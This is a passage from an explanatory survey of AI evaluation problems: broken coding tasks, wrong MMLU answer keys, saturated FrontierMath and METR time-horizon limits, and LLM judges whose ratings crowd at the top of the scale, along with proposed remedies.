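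The top score is surprisingly high given these counts. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes on broken tasks, at least | 56 | 105 |
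| Tasks labeled mainly as having weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes on tasks with other main faults, at least | about 26 | about 36 |

These are minimums. If the model passed broken and sound tasks at the same rate, between 161 and 200 of its passes came from broken ones.

Weak tests are the most innocent explanation for these passes, and they account for some of them. But as the last row shows, neither review labeled enough tasks as mainly under-tested to explain every pass, so the model must also have passed tasks whose main fault should have made them harder.

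It may have guessed the hidden requirements. Programmers follow conventions, and a model that reads the surrounding code can often work out what a function should be called. OpenAI's investigator agents had access to the code so that they could separate this kind of ambiguity from requirements that nobody could infer. But this distinction is a matter of judgment, and some "broken" tasks may just be hard.

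Memorized solutions are the remaining candidate. In February, OpenAI tested for memorization and found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it put a note about evidence of memorization beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7.

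Anyone with the label for each task could go a long way toward sorting this out, by comparing pass rates across the four fault types and checking whether models that pass the over-strict tasks use names that appear only in the original fix. OpenAI published its totals without those labels. Ganhotra argues that a leaderboard should come with its audit results and a second score on whatever cleaner subset exists. For SWE-Bench Pro, that second score is what a buyer of coding tools would most want to see. (CORE-Bench, whose regrading a later section describes, is a case where someone did the repair.)

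### Sixty-three wrong keys in MMLU

An engineer has to run and read code tasks to check them. In multiple-choice tests, suspect answer keys can be found with less work by looking for questions where strong models all give the same "wrong" answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 37 missed 160 of the questions, and the key was right for most of those. But on seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and for six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

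Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied this idea to MMLU itself in a preprint of December 1, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer for the other.

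One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. In the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous opposition from the models reliably indicated a wrong key, but it missed most of the errors. MMLU-Redux, the expert review published with *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had already corrected the keys to 85 of the questions. The 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of the original keys, so the method missed 51, or 60%. If it also caught 40% of the errors in questions that the experts never reviewed, the 29 new errors it found there imply about 73 errors among those questions, and the whole set would contain roughly 158 wrong keys, or 2.9%. This rough estimate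 suggests that scores above about 97% on these questions are weak evidence of which model knows more.

### Models as auditors of their own exams

Using agreement among models to correct the tests that grade them is risky because models often make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, 12 models would almost never choose the same wrong option by chance. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a test of image understanding, and found that when two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26% or 27%. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, all the models that gave a readable answer agreed on an option that differed from the key. The study calls these 134 questions only candidates for correction.

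Agreement among models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight model answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, the answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three ordinary sets and 79% of the time on an expert-level one. These figures assume the answer keys are correct, so some of the errors counted must be errors in the keys. The 12 models in the MMLU study were answering mostly undergraduate-level questions that nearly all of them get right, and consensus is most trustworthy on questions like these.

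Models can also make the same mistakes because they share bad instructions. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 company filings for a certain type of loan condition. About one in twenty of the filings that all four labeled as lacking the condition contained it. All 16 misses that Gun sampled came from rules the models shared, such as which part of the filing to read.

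A better audit hides the models' answers from the auditor. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 medical questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models in the study had missed, and 60 controls that all twelve had solved. The auditor saw each question with its options and key, but did not know which group the question came from. It flagged 136 keys or questions. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, upheld 125 of those flags. Dropping those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

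That rise is weak evidence that the flags were right, because deleting questions that models fail raises their scores whether or not the keys are wrong. The second reviewer may also add less than it seems to. *Unanimously Wrong* found that an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Information from outside the model helps more. In the same paper, retrieved documents containing arguments against the answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts and at most 5.5% of the right ones.

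Answer keys for old exams can sometimes be checked against the original exam materials. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged every statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, then had the keys checked by hand against those materials. Two keys were wrong. The other flagged questions were difficult, or depended on an image or another question that the models couldn't see.

This procedure still misses wrong keys that match a misconception the models share, because the models are all marked correct and nobody reviews the question. Only a random sample that includes questions the models "passed" can reveal these errors, and audits seldom include one. Until they do, corrections will tend to raise scores.

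### FrontierMath, repaired and then exhausted

FrontierMath, a set of original problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, had both troubles within a few months. Epoch first estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. OpenAI then found more mistakes than expected while testing its models. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to search for suspicious problems and had mathematicians review them. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had rejected correct answers, a flawless model could have scored only 62% on the original version.

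Scores kept climbing after the repairs. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the best result was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), gives 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and in September Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

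Here the questions are sound, as far as anyone knows, and there are simply no hard ones left. The tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score on the private ones moves in steps of 2.4 points. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct out of 41, and Fable 5's 90.2% to 37. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 87% to nearly 100% for Astra and from about 77% to 96% for Fable 5, so the test can't reliably separate them. (OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which complicates any comparison with its rivals.)

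In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test models on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem and a computer check of every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra therefore scores near the ceiling of one mathematics test and near the floor of another. The other four models can't be ranked by their scores of zero, just as they couldn't be if they had all scored 100%.

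### Why a flat curve does not mean that progress has stopped

A chart of Tier 4 scores can only be flat from here on. In the simplest item response model, the chance of solving a problem depends on the difference *d* between the model's ability and the problem's difficulty:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If ability grows by one unit with every new model, successive models score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99% on a test whose problems are all equally hard. The gains shrink from 23 points to about one even though ability grows at a constant rate. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the last three scores become 90%, 93% and 94%, and the curve appears to level off below 100%, which could be mistaken for a limit in the models' ability.

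The curve would also flatten if progress really had stopped, so a chart of this kind is not evidence for either view. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores rank models without measuring how far apart they are in ability, so a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Claims about the pace of progress need a benchmark on which models can still score higher.

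Evaluators can get some of that room by combining tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on an Epoch index built from many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Lee also reports that Fable 5.1 led on software engineering.

They can also score the old questions more strictly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models simple tasks in families of four related prompts. The top five scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Part of the spread widens simply because, if errors are independent, requiring four successes in a row turns 96% and 98% into 85% and 92%. This increases the noise along with the gap. The stricter rule is useful mainly because it measures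 something different from single-attempt accuracy, namely how far a user can rely on the model every time.

### What METR ran into with time horizons

The nonprofit evaluator METR uses a scale with no built-in maximum. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, could in principle grow from minutes to years.

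The tasks have a maximum length, though, and *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) states that those behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model solves most of the eight-hour tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task in the data, and the estimate depends on a few of the longest tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that estimated progress rose with that update from a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, to about tenfold a year. Newer models may account for some of the change, but tasks that are too short can make steady growth look slower than it is.

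*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November 2026. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, though these times are estimates. Measuring the times directly gets more expensive as tasks get longer, because a skilled person has to work through each one.

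The models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No unit test or answer key can grade work like this, so as models reach the ceiling on tasks that can be checked automatically, evaluators have to rely more on human readers or LLM judges.

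Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the checkable tasks were never a good guide to real work. He compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at the stricter standard of 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Some gap is expected because ordinary research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the comparison tests an extrapolation rather than METR's direct measurements. But a gap of that size means that a steep curve on checkable tasks should be interpreted as cautiously as a flat one. A steep curve shows that models are improving at tasks of that kind, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to work that can't be scored automatically.

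## Judge ratings that crowd at the top of the scale

Summaries, essays and advice have no answer key, so evaluators often have an LLM judge rate them from 1 to 10. Many judges give almost everything a 9 or a 10. Several models then score close to the maximum, as in the late FrontierMath results, but here their outputs may still differ greatly.

### How a judge arrives at a number

*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) used a typical judge to compare models that write summaries. The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the source document and one summary, then rates four qualities from 1 to 10: faithfulness, completeness, understandability and absence of hallucination (content the model made up). The prompt describes only three points on each scale and doesn't explain how an 8 differs from a 9. For completeness, a 10 covers all key information, a 5 misses important points and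 a 1 misses most of them.

The judge generates its rating the way it generates any other text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, perhaps 0.6 to "9" and 0.3 to "10", and the software picks one. The prompt doesn't contain the other models' summaries, so the judge can't rank this summary against them.

Judges give generous ratings partly because they see each response in isolation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used a dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt. They had 12 judges rate each response separately, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 5,000 prompts. The preferred responses often averaged above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically as a judge, gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues think this happens because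 most responses seem strong when a judge sees them alone.

A judge that lacks the correct answer also has trouble giving low marks with confidence. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had judges rate benchmark answers known to be correct or incorrect on a scale from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points, which is less than half of the available range. When the judges also received the correct answer, the averages for the same answers moved to 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap grew to 3.30 points.

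Broad criteria add to the crowding. Even when a prompt lists accuracy, depth and style as separate criteria, a judge may rate a response that seems good overall equally high on all three. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between a judge's scores on supposedly different criteria in the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. Averaging five ratings that are this closely correlated gives little more information than using one.

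### Eight summarizers with the same hallucination score

Fahimi and colleagues wanted to choose a model for a commercial product, but their judge's scores were too close together to help. They then tested five models on three public datasets of scientific papers, government reports and patents. Every model's average hallucination rating was at least 9.97 out of 10 on every dataset. The average over all four qualities differed by at most 0.41 points between models. When they translated the texts and the judge's prompt into nine other languages, hallucination averages stayed between 9.95 and 10.

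The scores were even closer on a private set of 445 contracts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average hallucination scores of eight models differed by at most 0.00225. If these are ratings divided by ten, the best and worst models were about ten rating points apart in total, which could come from ten contracts getting a 9 instead of a 10.

As an alternative, Fahimi and colleagues built an itemized score. A language model first extracts the facts and questions in the source document and labels each as a main point or a supporting detail. It also lists important people, products and other entities with their attributes. A judge then checks which items each summary preserves. The fact preservation score is

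$$\text{FPS} = \frac{M_s}{M_c}\left(1 - \frac{S_s}{S_c}\right)$$

where *M* counts main facts and *S* supporting ones, with the subscript *s* for the summary and *c* for the full list. A summary therefore gains by including main facts and loses by including details. The question score works in the same way, while the entity score is simply the share of attributes preserved.

These scores spread the eight models much further apart. Much of the spread comes from GPT-4o, which left out far more than the others, so the last column excludes GPT-4o.

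| Score on the contracts | Lowest | Highest | Span | Span without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rating | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness rating | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Completeness rating | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Fact preservation | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Question preservation | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Entity preservation | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

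A wider spread does not prove that a measurement is better. Fahimi and colleagues describe the spread only as resolving power and leave it to later work to test whether people prefer the summaries that score higher. Their own data give two more reasons for caution.

The itemized scores also measure something other than hallucination. The closest of them to a hallucination rating is the share of facts that a summary represents accurately, which ranged only from 0.95 to 1.00 on the contracts. It's quite possible that these models rarely invent anything when they summarize a contract, and that the hallucination ratings were crowded because the summaries really were alike in this respect. The models did differ in what they left out, and the original judge's completeness ratings reflected this. Those ratings put the eight models in the same order as fact and question preservation do, apart from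 two Gemini models that tie on the itemized scores. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest completeness rating and also leads on all three itemized scores, so a team that looked at completeness separately would have picked the same model without the new method.

The formula also depends on an assumption about what a summary is for. In one example, GPT-4o's summary preserves three of four main facts and two of three details, and scores 0.25. A smaller model's summary preserves two main facts and one detail, and scores 0.33. A lawyer might well prefer the first summary. On a set of screenshots from bug reports, human-written summaries scored lower on question preservation than those of all eight models. The models may write better summaries, or people may have been aiming for something the score doesn't reward.

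A judge's ratings can be spread too widely as well as too narrowly. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studied models that tidy up the output of decompilers, programs that turn machine code back into source code. An LLM judge and a human rater each preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the human's. Comparing only their rankings would have missed this disagreement. Because there was only one human rater, it isn't possible to tell from the study whether the judge or the human was wrong.

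### Omissions that looked like fabrications

The hallucination rating barely changed on single documents, but it fell sharply in another of Fahimi and colleagues' tests, where five models had to summarize a group of related documents in fewer than 100 words. Their average ratings dropped from almost 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 10.00 to 3.63 on one dataset, which makes it look as if the model invents things as soon as space is short.

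Fahimi and colleagues read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the judge often treated a missing detail as an unsupported claim. Fabrication was not the main cause of the low scores. The judge was comparing each 100-word summary with a reference text of about 450 to 600 words. One summary correctly stated that a permit program had been amended, but the judge could mark it down for omitting the number and year of the amending law, which the reference included.

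The prompt may have contributed to this confusion. Its description of a perfect faithfulness score rules out omissions as well as distortions, so a short summary can't earn a 10 even if every word is true. But the hallucination ratings also fell, although the prompt's description of hallucination doesn't mention omissions.

The itemized scores give another reason to doubt the ratings. An in-house model called Internal-L had the best hallucination rating under the word limit, about 7.0 on both datasets, but the lowest share of accurately represented facts in the itemized check, at 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest share, at 99%. Internal-L also exceeded 100 words most often. Longer summaries leave out less, which may explain its high rating, but Fahimi and colleagues note that their data can't establish this.

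### Where different judges crowd

How much ratings crowd at the top depends on the judge as well as the material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research-level mathematics problems, each with one solution by an expert and nine by language models. Five of the nine model solutions to each problem were wrong, so half of all the solutions deserved low marks. Four judges rated them from 1 to 10 with the same prompt. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but the two Qwen3 judges' ratings clustered near 10, especially those of the larger one.

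The Qwen judges were closer to the GPT-OSS judges at ranking solutions than the histograms suggest. Son and colleagues measured how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one, with ties counting half, so that guessing gives 50%. GPT-OSS-120B reached 71.4% and GPT-OSS-20B 69.0%, against 69.5% for the larger Qwen judge and 65.8% for the smaller. Repeated rating probably explains much of this. Each judge rated every solution 64 times, so a solution that usually got a 10 and occasionally a 9 could still be separated from one that got a 9 more often. With a single rating per solution, many of these differences would have become ties. The crowding matters more for accepting every solution above some mark than for ranking. For both Qwen judges, 53% of the wrong solutions scored above the average for their problem.

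Lenient ratings can also crowd at the bottom of a scale, if low scores are better. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models leave out medical information that a patient needs. It used a Gemini Flash judge to score the harm from omissions, with 0 as the best score. A more structured evaluation gave 729 of 767 responses a 0, 1 or 2, and the judge's most common score for each of these three groups was 0. Overall, the judge's scores averaged 0.91 points lower than the structured evaluation's.

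A judge's ratings can also cluster in the middle of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them, and gives a 0 to replies that maintain a boundary. One of its two judges rarely gave a 0 and rated such replies as neutral instead. In ordinary control conversations, its average was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the other judge. The likely cause was a clause in the instructions that was meant for one group of warning signs but that this judge applied to all seven. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

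Such agreement on rankings helps explain why crowding goes unnoticed. Evaluators often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ones, and a correlation doesn't depend on where on the scale the scores lie. In an audit of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that its judges had similar correlations, all between 0.47 and 0.56, although they differed widely in strictness.

### The numbers printed on the scale

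Even the choice of numbers affects the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini rate its own answers to 2,284 questions from six benchmarks on 13 different scales, without changing the answers or the grading criteria. They then converted every rating *r* on a scale from *L* to *U* to a common range:

$$r' = 100\,\frac{r-L}{U-L}$$

The converted ratings did not match across scales, so the judge was not using each scale in proportion. The mismatch was largest on scales with unusual limits.

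| Scale | Most common rating | Share of ratings | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

The judge seems biased toward certain numbers. On the scale that ends at 7.2, it usually gives a 7, which lowers an excellent answer's converted score by 20 points. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused far less trouble, although its limits are just as odd, because the 2.0 the judge usually gives is close to the top.

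Scores can also differ between ordinary scales, not just on unusual ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the rescaled scores for the same answers averaged 97.4 on the scale from 0 to 5 and 93.3 on the scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Four points can be the difference between first and third place on a leaderboard. The ranking stays the same if every model loses the same four points, but comparing scores from studies that used different scales is less safe.

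The size of the effect varies with the judge. Kim and colleagues compared ratings on a 0-to-5 scale with ratings on a 0.74-to-1.48 scale for science and mathematics questions. The converted ratings differed by more than ten points in 5% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus, 13% for GPT-5.4 and 99% for Llama-3.1-8B. The language of the instructions also mattered. On the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, GPT-5-mini gave English answers the maximum rating 34% of the time when instructed in English and 14% when instructed in Chinese.

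Many of the questions had definite answers that GPT-5-mini got right, and a judge should give full marks to correct solutions. The 78.9% share of top marks is therefore not enough on its own to show that the judge was generous.

### A blunt judge or uniformly good work

To find out whether the judge is failing to distinguish quality or the material is good, an evaluator can give the judge material known to be worse. If the ratings stay where they were, the judge is failing to distinguish quality. If they fall and spread out, the original material was probably good.

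Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, did this in a study of 27 languages. Most of the texts they used were human-written reference answers, and average ratings for question answering and much of the translation came out above 4.5 out of 5. To check whether the judges could give lower marks at all, they also had them rate real model outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages. These are the results for translation and summarization together, where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

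| Judge | Mean, human references | Mean, AfroBench outputs | SD, human references | SD, AfroBench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

All three judges gave the model outputs lower and more varied ratings than the references, so they do not rate every text highly. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different texts and nobody checked that each lower rating went to a worse output. It also tests only a large difference in quality. A judge that can tell a poor Yoruba translation from a professional one may still be unable to rank two professional ones, which is closer to what comparing the best models requires.

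Son and colleagues' mathematics problems are a stricter test because people had checked every solution. Half of the solutions were wrong, yet the Qwen judges' ratings stayed near 10, so uniformly good solutions can't explain these ratings.

Grading known good answers can also reveal a judge that rates too low. With a plain prompt, Gemma 27B gave the human-written answers used by Mehrabi and colleagues an average of 2.29 out of 5. Under the other prompts, its ratings were in line with the other judges'. Someone who had used the plain prompt to grade a new model, without first grading the reference answers, could easily have blamed the new model for the low scores.

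### How a cap creates a false interaction

When ratings crowd at the top of the scale, they hide differences between texts and can also produce false findings. Suppose a researcher tests whether a judge rates texts higher when they are labeled as the work of a famous expert. The label would add exactly one point to every text, but the scale stops at 10, so a text already rated 10 shows no increase.

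| | Weaker answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without the label | 7 | 9.5 |
| What the label would produce on an unlimited scale | 8 | 10.5 |
| Average rating with the label | 8 | 10 |
| Observed gain | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The label appears to help weak answers twice as much as strong ones. Statisticians call such a difference between two effects an interaction, and this one comes entirely from the cap on the ratings. The researcher might give the plausible but wrong explanation that the judge relies on reputation when an answer's quality is doubtful.

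As with any bias, collecting more answers doesn't help, and a large enough study will declare the false interaction statistically significant.

The same distortion occurs when only some of the ratings reach the top. Let *Y* be the rating that the judge would give on an unlimited scale, with average *μ*, and let *U* be the cap. If the average shifts slightly while the spread of ratings stays the same, the observed average changes at the rate

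$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,E[\min(Y,U)] = P(Y<U)$$

The measured size of a small effect is its true size multiplied by the share of ratings below the cap. If 30% of one group's ratings and 80% of another's are at the maximum, the same small improvement will appear at 70% of its true size in the first group and 20% in the second, so it will look 3.5 times as large in the first. On Kim and colleagues' 0-to-5 scale, where 78.9% of ratings were at the top, about a fifth of the improvement would be visible.

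Studies of judge bias are especially exposed to this problem, because they often compare groups of different quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), for example, tells judges that they or another model wrote a text, which may or may not be true. Its statistical model is, in essence,

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L\,\text{label} + \beta_A\,\text{actual author} + \beta_{LA}\,(\text{label}\times\text{actual author})$$

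with extra terms for the judge and the text. The last coefficient measures whether the label's effect depends on who really wrote the text. If the judges already rate their own texts close to the maximum, this coefficient can differ from zero even when the label is worth the same to every text. Before interpreting it, a reader needs to know how many ratings in each group were at the top without any label. (The next section deals with whether judges favor their own work.)

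The ceiling can't create an effect for a label that has none or turn a uniform gain into a loss. If a label raises one group's ratings and lowers another's, the ceiling alone can't explain the result.

However, compression can reverse the sign of an average difference when an experiment changes the whole mix of replies. For example, three control replies might deserve 0, 0 and 2 on a harm scale, while three replies under the experimental condition each deserve 1. The experimental condition is then worse by a third of a point on average. A judge that never gives a 0 rates the controls 1, 1 and 2 and the experimental replies 1 each, so the experimental condition looks better by a third of a point.

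Something similar seems to have happened in *CoMPASS*. All its planned tests subtract the score in a control conversation from the score in a conversation designed to provoke the behavior. Only one of the 24 differences was negative with the judge that used the 0, but eight were negative with the judge that avoided it. Those eight included all three dimensions for both Claude models, whose control scores had been the lowest and so had the most room to rise. *CoMPASS* therefore presents the ranking of chatbots as its main finding and treats the effect sizes as specific to one judge.

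### Which remedies work

Girrbach and colleagues' data suggest that a finer scale, the obvious fix, helps less than one would expect. They checked how often each judge gave a higher rating to the response that GPT-4 preferred, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then on one from 1 to 10. The shares of ties and reversals in the table are differences between the published figures. The last column assumes that a coin toss settles each tie.

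| Judge | Scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Tie | Disagrees | Accuracy after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% | 64% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51% |

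The finer scale broke many ties for all three judges. For Llama, more of the broken ties went the right way than the wrong way. For InternLM they split evenly, so the finer scale spread out its scores without making them more informative. GPT-4's preferences are only a stand-in for human ones.

Describing the points on the scale more fully is easy, but it doesn't reliably stop crowding. Son and colleagues used a prompt that described nearly the whole range from 1 to 10 and stated that partial arguments were insufficient, but the Qwen judges' ratings still crowded near the top. For the two GPT-OSS judges, replacing this prompt with a 0-to-7 grading scheme or a simple question about correctness left the ranking of solutions largely unchanged, with correlations above 0.9.

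Kim and colleagues tried telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent response. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of mathematics ratings that were off by more than ten points fell from 65% to 3%. On Arena-Hard's open-ended requests, it fell only from 97% to 72%. The instruction makes different scales agree better because the judge gives more answers the top mark, so it won't help anyone who needs to distinguish between those answers.

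Giving the judge the correct answer seems to help more, since the gap doubled in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. This is possible only for questions that have one, and errors in the answer key can mislead the judge.

Another approach recovers information that the judge discards when it settles on a single number. Instead of taking the most likely rating, the evaluator averages all of them, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

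$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,p(i)$$

Suppose a judge rates two essays and "9" is the most likely rating for both, with a probability of 0.55. For the first essay, "10" has a probability of 0.40 and "8" has 0.05. For the second, "10" has 0.05 and "8" has 0.40. The printed ratings tie at 9, but averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gives 9.35 and 8.65. Girrbach and colleagues found that this method matched or beat ordinary ratings on most tests of picking the better response, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy. It also removes the randomness of sampling.

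The method requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers, and the judge must give its rating without first writing out its reasoning. The method also fails when the probabilities are poor. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, could not follow the prompt, and Qwen3 14B's probabilities were badly calibrated. For such models, Girrbach and colleagues trained a small classifier (a probe) on the judge's internal activations and recovered a usable signal. Asking the judge whether a response is good and using the probability of "yes" worked for picking the better of two responses, but not as a graded score, because the probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1.

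Itemized checks show a reader which fact a summary lost. But they depend on the list of items, and in Fahimi and colleagues' system the same model writes the list and grades against it. Yes-or-no checks also discard degrees of quality. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) proves that some changes in a judge's underlying scores leave every pattern of yes-or-no verdicts unchanged. For example, if 84% of outputs pass a single criterion, the average score across all outputs could be one point above the pass mark with a standard deviation of one, or two points above it with a standard deviation of two. Adding a middle grade, such as "partly", creates a second cutoff that distinguishes the two cases. In the paper, this fix works if the underlying scores are normally distributed.

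Comparing two outputs side by side avoids the problem of a maximum rating, because the judge only has to choose the better one. A later section covers how much precision this adds.

When the ratings have already been collected, a Tobit model can allow for the cap. It treats a rating at the maximum as "this high or higher" and estimates the effect on an underlying scale with no upper limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to a survey in which people answered from 1 to 5 after reading AI-written scenarios about policy risks. In its second study, the scenarios raised the share of people choosing the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. On one question in the first study, about 27% of people chose the maximum with or without the scenarios, and the two methods gave the same estimate.

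This correction assumes that opinions continue beyond the top of the scale in a known pattern, usually a normal distribution. That assumption suits people's attitudes better than it suits some judge ratings. It is reasonable for the quality of an essay, which could always be better. It makes less sense for hallucination, because a summary with no invented claims cannot do any better and 10 is its correct rating. The model also cannot recover much when nearly every rating is at the maximum. On Fahimi and colleagues' contracts, a handful of ratings below 10 would determine the whole estimate, and an evaluator would learn more by reading those few summaries.

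## Judge preferences for order, length, style and the judge's own work

A judge that compares two answers side by side can't reach the top or bottom of a rating scale, because it doesn't use one. But the answers usually differ in length and layout as well as content, and the judge may favor one for those reasons, because it came first, or because the judge or a closely related model wrote it. Such a preference gives every model that shares the favored feature an advantage that more questions won't remove. To isolate the preference, an evaluator has to change one feature and keep everything else the same, which is harder for some features than for others.

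### Which answer comes first

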